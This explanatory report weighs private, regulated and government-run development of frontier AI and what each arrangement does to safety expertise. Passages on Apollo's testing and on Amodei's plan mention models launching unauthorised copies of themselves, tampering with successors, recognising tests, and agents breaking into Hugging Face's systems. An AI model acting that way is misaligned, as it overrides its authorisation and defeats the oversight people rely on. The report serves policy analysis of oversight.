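# Public or private development of safety-critical AI, and what it does to safety expertise

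## Who builds, buys and checks advanced AI

An AI system is safety-critical if its failure or misuse could cause serious harm. The term covers software that controls a train or reads a medical scan. Here it also covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. They write code, answer questions in biology and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In late 2026 private firms build the leading frontier models. Governments test them, buy access to them and restrict exports of the chips they run on. The United States government is also discussing owning part of the firms.

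Safety expertise is the knowledge and skill needed to design a system to be safe, test it, run it safely, or judge someone else's claim that it is safe. A firm that builds a frontier model needs people with this expertise, and so does a government that relies on the model or wants to restrain it. What these people can learn depends a good deal on who employs them and what their employer lets them access.

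### From private firm to government agency

AI development can be more or less public, and arrangements differ in who employs the engineers, who has the model's weights and who can stop the work. The weights are the very large file of numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run and alter the model.

| Arrangement | Who employs the engineers | Who holds the model | Who can stop the work |
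|---|---|---|---|
| Private firm under general law | The firm | The firm | The firm's managers and board; a court, usually after some harm |
| Regulated firm | The firm | The firm | The firm; a regulator, if the law lets it refuse or withdraw permission |
| Firm selling to government | The firm | The firm, though the customer may run a copy on its own network | The firm; the customer can end only its own purchase |
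| Firm partly owned by the state | The firm | The firm | The firm; the state, if its shares carry enough votes or a veto |
| Contractor-operated laboratory | The contractor | The government | The government department that pays for the work |
| An agency's own staff | The government | The government | The agency's leadership; the legislature, through the budget |

Under regulation, sales to government and state shareholding, the firm still employs the engineers and keeps the model weights on its own machines. At a contractor-operated laboratory, the government owns the site and a company or university runs it under contract, as at Los Alamos and most other US national laboratories. The scientists work on a public mission but are not civil servants. The most public arrangement is in-house development, in which a government's own employees do the work in its own facilities, as they do at the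 US Naval Research Laboratory.

One firm can fall under several of these headings: it may have a regulator, sell to a defence ministry and be partly owned by the state. The right to stop the work also varies in strength. A customer that cancels a contract ends only its own use of the model, and the firm goes on developing it for everyone else. The seller can also refuse. Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* mentions Anthropic's resistance to the Pentagon over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

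### Four kinds of safety expertise

Design is the skill of building a system so that it behaves safely. Designers choose training data, teach a model to refuse dangerous requests without making it useless for ordinary ones, and add filters to catch what the model lets through. Nobody can tell from a description whether such a change works, so designers have to train the model again, look at the result and try something else. This takes the weights, the training software and a great many chips. A remedy that works on a small model may fail on a large one, which limits what an outsider with a modest budget can learn. Designers also depend on the colleagues who gathered the data and wrote the training code, because odd behaviour often originates in that data or code.

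A tester finds out what a system can do and how it fails. Anyone can question a model through the interface that customers use, and a good tester learns plenty that way, but a low score is ambiguous. The model may lack the ability, the tester may have asked badly, or the safeguards may be blocking an ability that a determined attacker could bring out. To tell these apart, testers want a version with the safeguards off, permission to retrain it, and computing power for long runs. They also need specialists, such as a virologist to judge whether an answer about a virus would really help someone trying to make one.

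Operation begins when people start using the system. Operators watch for misuse, protect the model's weights from theft and decide, sometimes within minutes, whether to switch a feature off. Most of their evidence comes from records of live use, which an outside body sees only if the operator shares them. Firms use other AI models to screen this use, which takes additional computing power. People learn this work largely by handling incidents alongside colleagues who have dealt with earlier ones.

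The last of the four skills is judging other people's claims, which means working out whether the evidence in a developer's safety report supports its conclusion. This takes more than access to the report. A reader who has never run the tests will struggle to notice which one is missing, and checking a doubtful result means repeating the test, which requires the model and the chips to run it. A lone expert in a ministry also has no colleague nearby to point out when a doubt is misplaced. Governments need this skill under every arrangement in the table, including in-house development, where one office has to assess another's work.

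Much of this expertise is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and cannot fully write down. Suppose a manual tells testers to have a model try fifty times to break into a practice computer network and count the successes. The model fails every time, and a newcomer records a zero. A tester with two years' practice reads the transcripts, sees that the model lost most of its time to a badly configured terminal, fixes it and counts eleven successes on the next run. Someone could add a line about terminals to the manual, but the next fault will be somewhere else. An organisation that wants this knowledge has to hire people who have it, or let its staff work beside them for a while.

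### The position in late 2026

The best-known US developers of frontier models are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their main foreign competitors are Chinese firms. Governments have mostly taken other roles. Some run AI safety institutes, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, which test advanced models but do not build them. Many also fund AI capacity. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) lists European spending on "AI factories", Gulf sovereign wealth, and India's public funding and computing power for domestic firms. India's government may take a small stake in one of those firms, Sarvam AI, according to reports cited by Kalash.

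Rules for AI developers were still changing at the end of the year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a redraft of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would expand safety incident reporting and require audits where AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. It also reports that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. That power would go well beyond audits and reports, and officials would need confidence in their own technical judgement to use it.

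The proposals that drew the most attention in 2026 concerned ownership, and they had a precedent in chipmaking. In August 2025 the US government agreed to put $8.9 billion into Intel for a 9.9% stake, using money it had already awarded the company but not yet paid. *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Intel's own filing described the holding as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. The government has more control over US Steel, where a single "golden share" lets it veto some of the company's decisions, according to CBS News in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

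The figure of 41 companies comes from the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes state ownership. Cato's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* lists only 15 of the 41 deals as closed, with four closed in part and 22 at the announcement stage. The examples CBS News gives are in chipmaking, steel, magnets and mining, and none of them develops frontier models.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) suggests a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The paper calls its policy ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The fund would invest in AI developers and in the wider set of firms that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The paper leaves open how to finance the fund. Gardels points to an earlier proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for an annual tax of 2.5% of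 market value on companies above a certain size, payable in shares.

On 5 June, President Trump told reporters about a concept in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies". *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a CNBC report that White House officials had been discussing the idea with Altman for more than a year, in a version where OpenAI would donate the shares. By early July, the reported stake was 5% of the company (Deutscher, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, 2026). Altman also suggested that other leading AI companies contribute a similar stake to a government-run fund, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*, which in November still described all this as an idea under discussion.

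Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wanted ten times as much. His bill of 18 June would levy a one-time tax on AI companies, payable in stock, that would give the public half of each company taxed. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Firms with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations, within 90 days according to Thomson Reuters's *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000.

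Besides differing in size from OpenAI's fund, the Sanders bill would create a seven-member commission to vote the public's shares. The President would nominate its members and the Senate would confirm them. On paper, the commission could stop the work by voting to block decisions it thought harmful. However, the senator's announcement does not mention any engineers or testers to advise it, and commissioners who cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one would have to rely mostly on what the company tells them.

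Kalash wants a separate fund to hold any public shares in an AI company, with voting rights capped or suspended, because he fears that a state with money in the company will be slower to investigate it. The government would earn revenue from such a stake but learn nothing about the models. His other suggestions are more relevant to safety expertise. He thinks governments could offer firms public computing power or contracts in exchange for safety testing and for safety documents held in escrow by a third party in case the firm fails.

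Roll Call wrote that the Sanders bill was unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January 2027, but the bill would have to be reintroduced and would probably need the President's signature. Trump has said that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on the economics, but it is unclear whether he would accept a commission with a veto.

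### Soft nationalization

Nationalization transfers a firm, or control over it, to the state. Soft nationalization is growing state control through contracts, equity stakes, security rules and vetoes, without full ownership. The term reflects a forecast that a government worried about national security will adopt one policy after another as events seem to require, until regulating the AI industry is hard to distinguish from running it.

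A government can apply each lever weakly or strongly. It might first require firms to report large training runs, then to ask permission before starting one, then to hold a licence, and in an extreme case it might forbid the work. Inside the firm, it might start by placing resident officials, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with its inspectors at power plants, and later take board seats and a say in choosing executives. It might also restrict which foreign employers researchers may join, classify research findings or, in an extreme case, require researchers to work for the state. These last measures directly affect where safety experts work and what they may tell one another.

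Analysts who expect this path think outright seizure is unlikely. Some frontier developers belong to companies worth more than a trillion dollars and are closely tied to the rest of the business, so a takeover would be very expensive and would meet fierce resistance in the courts and in Congress. Policymakers also tend to credit competition for the American lead in AI. If a government mainly wants to keep the technology from rivals and control its military uses, it can do much of that without owning the developers.

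Critics answer that these reasons apply only in ordinary times. They say a government convinced that AI far beyond human ability was close, and might escape control, would find the money and the legal authority. This seems right, but officials rarely become that alarmed overnight, and they would probably try milder measures in the years before. On a broad definition, the process is already under way, as Kalash argues, citing equity stakes, export controls and dependence on government contracts.

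All of these levers take skill to use. An official who must approve a training run has to understand the plan, and a resident inspector who cannot follow the engineers' conversation will report very little. The central question is therefore how each arrangement affects the supply of people who can make advanced AI safe or recognize when it is unsafe, and whether those people work where the decisions are made.

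There are three main views on who should develop advanced AI. Some people argue that development should stay in private firms, which already have the experts and computing power, while government builds enough expertise to oversee them. Others argue that the state should develop the most dangerous systems itself, because commercial pressure makes developers less careful and outsiders cannot properly judge a system they have not built. A third group favours a mixture, such as a contractor-operated laboratory, which they hope would combine private recruitment and technical skill with public control.

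## The case for private development under public oversight

Many people who want frontier development to stay in private firms accept that AI could do enormous harm. They think a move into the state would raise the danger, because it would cut safety researchers off from the models, machines and colleagues they depend on. Their argument has four steps:

1. Safety research needs the newest models in hand.
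2. Private firms have those models, along with the computing power and staff to study them.
3. Moving development to a government would break up teams that work.
4. A state that does not build AI can regulate it without judging its own work.

### Safety research beside the newest models

Alignment research tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares doing this research on 2023 models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Those models could not act coherently in the world, let alone deceive anyone or mount a cyberattack, so researchers could learn little from them about how a system with those abilities goes wrong. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

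Researchers also need to see a model early. Until recently, outside testers often received only the finished version, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a firm may use a model internally long before releasing it. In that time, a badly aligned model could launch unauthorised copies of itself or tamper with its successor. Safety also depends on the firm's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs, and testers cannot examine those by questioning the model. Some models also recognise when they are being tested. Apollo cites the incident in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and says the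 problem arose much earlier in development than the stage at which outsiders usually test. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants a place inside the firms, but its reasons are sound.

These are reasons to have safety researchers work alongside developers, whoever employs them. A government laboratory with the newest models would allow this equally well. The case for private firms therefore depends on what they already have and what would be destroyed by moving the work to government.

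AI firms also compete for safety researchers, who can choose between employers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". A single government project would have no domestic rival to lose recruits to. However, the evidence is one employer's recollection, and the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may name whatever practice makes them look like a good fit for Anthropic.

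The claim about breaking up teams rests on tacit knowledge. If half of a team accepts government jobs and the other half goes elsewhere, each half loses people it used to ask about the training code and data. This is a strong objection to a new agency that hires from scratch, but a much weaker one to a government that buys a company's shares and leaves its staff, offices and pay alone.

Keeping the state out of development also protects the regulator from a conflict of interest. A department that has spent billions on a model and promised it to the armed forces will be reluctant to declare it unsafe. Congress broke up the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the agency both promoted and licensed nuclear power. But a government can acquire an interest in AI without building any, through the shareholdings that worry Kalash or by relying on developers' models to run its own offices.

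### Thierer's argument against government control

Adam Thierer made a broader case in June 2026 in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets. He argues that every major revolution in communications technology brings calls for political control in the name of safety, security or jobs. He says such calls followed the debut of ChatGPT and came again after Anthropic judged its Mythos model too powerful for immediate public release.

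He rejects outright government ownership and soft nationalization, in which he includes wealth-sharing partnerships, whether the proposal comes from progressives, populists, national security hawks or the AI companies themselves. He thinks all such proposals assume that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets and decentralized experimentation. He also thinks the history of government control over communications technologies shows the danger such control poses to competition, innovation, national competitiveness and free speech.

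Thierer's main economic point is that markets are a "discovery process". Nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, so many firms try different ones and the failures drop out. Under state ownership, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop, and he expects markets to stagnate as a result. If governments want to share the wealth from AI or limit its harms, he thinks they should use broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulation.

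The same reasoning can apply to safety methods. Several firms trying different ways to train and monitor models should find more good methods than a single project that settles on one approach early. But competition eliminates only the failures that customers notice and dislike. Customers can see when a chatbot refuses too many harmless requests, but not when a firm skips a test for a disaster that has not yet happened, so the market may reward the firm for the time it saved.

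Thierer also treats very different policies as one. He writes that all of them involve government control of the technology through "top-down plans and pressure". That fairly describes Senator Sanders's commission, which could vote half of a company's shares, but not a small passive holding like the one in Intel, which gives officials no say over technical work.

### Whether governments know and care less

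Some years ago, people worried about human extinction from AI also commonly argued against nationalization on the grounds that governments knew and cared much less about this risk than the leading firms did. Founders and staff at several of those firms had worried about extinction for years, while officials mostly talked about staying ahead of China. Supporters of a government project answered that officials were unaware of the risk rather than indifferent to it, and that staff hired from the companies would bring their concern with them. Some opponents agreed that their objection would weaken as more specialists entered government.

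The argument about knowledge still largely holds in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a frontier company's systems and the company's own. If specialist testers are behind, most government departments are probably further behind. Public testing institutes have narrowed the gap, but they work on models that others have built.

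Judging by their public statements, the heads of the leading AI firms are more worried about AI than President Trump or Xi Jinping. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the commentator Alberto, reports that Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi called it a "Cold War playbook". Trump has also praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

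Other officials have pressed the companies harder than they would like. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the whole industry, and the redrafted FRONTIER Act would require audits. How government compares with the firms therefore now depends on which part of government is meant. A national project would probably answer to the President, though, and the old worry about that arrangement remains strong.

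### Amodei's plan and the pledges

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Amodei published in September, is the fullest case for private development from someone who runs a frontier developer. He gives two reasons for alarm. AI systems have begun to speed up the building of their successors (recursive self-improvement), and he fears this could become too fast for people to understand and control the results. He also thinks that a group of agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He wants companies to keep improving their models, but more slowly, so that safety work can catch up.

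The plan begins with embedded evaluators, a team of outsiders to whom each frontier company would give lasting access like that of an employee. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help to assess models during training. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since some supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Embedded evaluators would also make other promises credible, because a company that agrees to slow down needs to know that its rivals are slowing down too.

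Amodei then wants frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He writes that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he wants companies to start with voluntary standards in the meantime because legislation is slow. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance can be verified. Amodei would keep restricting China's access to advanced chips during this process.

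Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this did not commit him to any policy. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from public release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. On 29 September several leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

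Cooperation between governments has produced less. In November Amodei welcomed a US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents, but the hotline does not limit the pace of development. He also set out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

### What the evaluators have received

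The companies were soon negotiating over what outsiders could publish. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, cites people familiar with the talks who said that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

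On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing what was removed.

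Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report and needs permission to publish. Accenture, a consulting firm, is a more awkward choice. Anthropic will pay it directly and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should do no other significant business with the companies they assess.

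OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether models have attempted this in tests or internal use, and whether anyone would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. Goodfire, the fourth, studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

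These are serious projects, but they give the assessors much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to staff and that none can read the internal messaging system. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI answers that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge.

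Embedded evaluators could add to the supply of safety expertise, because they learn how frontier development works without being employed by a developer. But so far, the people gaining this experience work for private organisations. A government learns what those organisations publish, and its own staff get no practice. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would make it harder to compare practices.

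### Commercial pressure and the proposed remedies

The main objection is that a company can employ excellent safety staff and overrule them. Suppose they ask for two more months of testing before a release. The delay would cost revenue and might lose customers to a competitor. The managers who decide must also satisfy investors, so they may approve the release even if they take the warning seriously. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls the present situation "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". He notes that Anthropic was winning this race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

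In October OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. Formosa Deportiva quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, that is a problem whoever is right, because evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look.

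Anthropic's record is mixed. The latest version of its safety policy drops an earlier commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, includes this change in a list that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, along with Amodei's reply. Amodei points to decisions that cost the company money, including delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. A company that sometimes gives up revenue for safety is better than one that never does, but the public cannot know in advance when it will do so.

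Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He and others who favour private development want the law to add the pressure that self-regulation lacks. Under liability law, a company that fails to take reasonable care pays for the harm it causes, which gives its managers a financial reason to listen to the safety staff. Amodei wants liability to remain in force alongside new regulation, and he does not think complying with the regulation should protect a company from being sued. Liability works best when a court can trace the harm to a company and the company can afford the damages. A catastrophe could cost far more than any developer owns, and beyond the point of bankruptcy, greater harm does not increase the financial penalty.

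Audits can find a problem before anyone is hurt, but they are weakened because the company usually writes the document under review and often chooses the reviewer. Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk reports but does not see how to specify a report that a determined company could not game. He notes that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. The companies also lobby over the rules. A draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in the autumn would have overridden significant parts of state law, whereas Amodei wrote in November that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas.

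Licensing puts the most pressure on a developer, because the company cannot release a model, or in a stricter version train one, until an official agrees. Amodei has moved some way towards this. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, argues for government authority to intervene in the deployment of dangerous systems, according to Outlook India. Thierer's preference for generally applicable rules seems to exclude a special licence for AI, so supporters of private ownership disagree about how much power the overseer should have. Licensing also requires more expertise in government than liability or audits do, because an official who refuses a licence has to explain the decision to a company whose engineers know the model far better, and may have to defend it in court.

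## The case for a government-run project

Some people think the state should direct the engineers who build frontier models instead of licensing their work, and they give two different arguments. The security argument is that the most powerful AI will be a weapon, and that a democracy should keep its weapons under government command. The public-interest argument is that AI models are too useful to leave to investors, who may exploit the public or lose interest. Safety experts would have very different jobs in the locked, secret laboratory that the first argument leads to than in the open one that the second leads to.

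### The security argument

The best-known case for a government-run project is *The Project* (2024), a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expects companies to be close to building superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, before the end of the decade. He thinks a lead of a few months in such systems might decide a war, and he finds it absurd to suppose that the US government would leave them to a start-up.

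He is most worried about who would be in command. If private firms develop superintelligence, their chief executives will control something comparable to a nuclear arsenal, and he thinks they might even become able to overthrow the government. The firms also employ unvetted staff, any of whom could misuse the system unnoticed. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the US armed forces, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies, he writes, collapsed at their first test. He presumably means the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023. He adds that a private company probably cannot stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the model weights.

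Aschenbrenner doubts that companies under commercial pressure will slow down for safety when they should. He imagines a moment when tests of a model's alignment give ambiguous results and its developers no longer understand what is going on. Delaying the next training run by three months might settle the matter, but intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He thinks regulators would be useless at that point, because their careful evaluations take years and the situation would be changing every week. He wants a government to decide whether to "spend some of our lead" on safety.

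A chain of command settles who decides, but the person at the top still needs experienced testers who can tell a badly designed test from a real warning. Aschenbrenner does not claim that officials have this skill. He says he is not confident that a government project would be competent, only that the alternative is closer to "praying for the best". His own history of the atomic bomb also shows the government responding slowly. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for research money and received just $6,000. For months in 1941, the government's uranium committee ignored a British report that a bomb was coming.

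Aschenbrenner thinks the government would probably work with AI companies much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than seize them. Cloud providers, AI companies and the government might form a joint venture, with the companies merging into it "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). The core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and accept vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. Private companies could return to civilian applications once the most dangerous period had passed, much as Boeing used what it learned from military bombers to build the 707 airliner.

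Many researchers could keep their employer and their colleagues, which partly answers the objection that a move to government would break up working teams. But a merger would also combine groups that have trained different models with different code. Aschenbrenner thinks the government would need about two years to tighten security, prepare its own officials and get a merged laboratory working, so he wants it to start early. If it steps in only when superintelligence is imminent, people who have only just started working together will have to make the most dangerous decisions.

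His main claim is a forecast that a government project is inevitable and will be under way by 2027 or 2028, though he writes that nobody knows whether it will be any good. In late 2026 the US government is discussing minority shareholdings and relying on voluntary pledges, so the forecast could still come true, but only with a sharp change of policy. Even a correct forecast would not show that government control makes a technology safer.

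### The Commission's "Manhattan Project-like" programme

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a government body that advises Congress on relations between the two countries, asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI commonly means AI that matches or exceeds humans at every kind of mental work. The request was the first of the key recommendations in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members voted for.

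The Commission lists two specific actions. Congress would authorise and fund multiyear contracts for the executive branch to sign with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX Rating", the highest priority in the US system for defence orders, so that suppliers would serve the project before their other customers. Despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project, the engineers would apparently stay in the companies. Tong reports in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the Commission stressed public-private partnerships and gave no specific investment strategy.

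Neither action concerns safety. The Commission does not say who would test the systems or what result should stop the work. Even its target is unclear, because it defines AGI as AI "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, then adds that such AI would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A contractor might meet the first standard years before anyone met the second, and officials would need considerable technical skill to judge a contractor's claim to have built AGI. The Commission did recognise a shortage of such skill at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, and the same list of recommendations asks Congress to pay for more in-house experts there.

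Politics at the time did not favour caution either. Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) described a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China, while the Trump administration and Congress intended little regulation of AI. Such a government could fund a project generously with little scrutiny of its safety.

### National laboratories for the public benefit

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want public ownership for a different reason. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), first published in The Guardian in August, they note that the founders of both companies feared what unrestrained corporate development would do to society and promised to do better. They argue that market incentives then turned both companies into the kind the founders had warned against.

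Their proposal applies only if the companies fail financially, which they consider plausible. A frontier model costs a great deal to train and loses most of its value within months, when a newer one appears. The best models perform similarly, which holds prices down, and open-source and Chinese developers give away models that are only a few months behind. Investors may therefore decide that the companies will never make lasting profits. Schneier and Sanders think the staff and products would still be valuable to the public, and that the government should "catch the companies as they fall". Neither company has failed so far.

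The proposal would divide each company in two. The research and product teams would become something like national laboratories, and Congress would scrutinise them more closely than venture capitalists ever have. The data centres would operate like electricity or water utilities, with local or regional owners and strict rules on what they could charge. The laboratories would publish their models, train only on properly licensed data and take no money from advertisers. They would aim for useful AI instead of AGI, and would save resources by avoiding the training runs that competing firms duplicate. The proposal cites the public AI laboratories that already exist in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore.

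Pay would follow civil-service scales, and employees who disliked this could leave. The proposal cites the founders' original mission as a reason to stay, but it is doubtful that enough specialists would accept such pay. The proposal is also modelled on the US national laboratories, yet the scientists at most of them are not civil servants, so a laboratory on civil-service pay would be more like an ordinary government agency.

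Schneier and Sanders say little about how a public laboratory would test a dangerous model or when it would withhold one. Releasing models openly would help safety expertise in some ways, because university researchers and foreign institutes could study them without anyone's permission. But it would also let anyone remove the safeguards. That risk is tolerable only for models too modest to help make a biological weapon, so their plan depends on the laboratories actually giving up the pursuit of AGI. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wants the government to take over the development of AGI.

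### Altman's remark

Sam Altman, whose company a government project would absorb, has also expressed some sympathy for the idea. On 28 February 2026, while answering questions on X, he wrote that he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", Futurism reported. But when asked whether the government might nationalize OpenAI, he said that he obviously did not know and that it did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory". Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal* also quotes him as saying that a close partnership between governments and AI companies is "super important".

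The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow its models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused because it wanted exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to designate the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same evening.

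Altman made the remark while defending that agreement to a hostile audience. He conceded that the deal "was definitely rushed", according to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026), and said he had wanted to calm a conflict that might damage the whole industry. Fortune notes that the conflict had raised the prospect of the government nationalizing an AI laboratory. Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly dismissed the deal's apparent limits on military use as "window dressing". Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that Altman called the government's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent".

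The journalist Casey Newton, quoted in Futurism, thinks Altman does not want nationalization, at least for now, and that seems the natural reading. The remark shows that the idea is respectable among people who build frontier models, but Altman gave no testable argument for it.

### Seven safety features for a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, supplies much of the practical detail that the other proposals lack. She assumes that the US government has already merged AGI development into a single project under its direct control and asks how to make that project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the government should do this. Her recommendations are informed opinion about a project that does not exist, based on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance and on precedents from other fields.

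She begins with the flow of information, because the technical staff will see trouble before their leaders do. They would report every few months, after each set increase in computing power (adjusted for more efficient methods), and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list of dangerous abilities. She considers writing that list and designing the tests, which must come first, a major research task in itself. Urgent warnings would travel through a channel like CRITIC, the system US agencies use to alert the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could take it anonymously, through a representative, to a panel of experts outside their chain of command. They would also need stronger legal protection, because current law covers contractors who report a "substantial and specific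 danger", and the danger from an AI model is rarely specific in advance.

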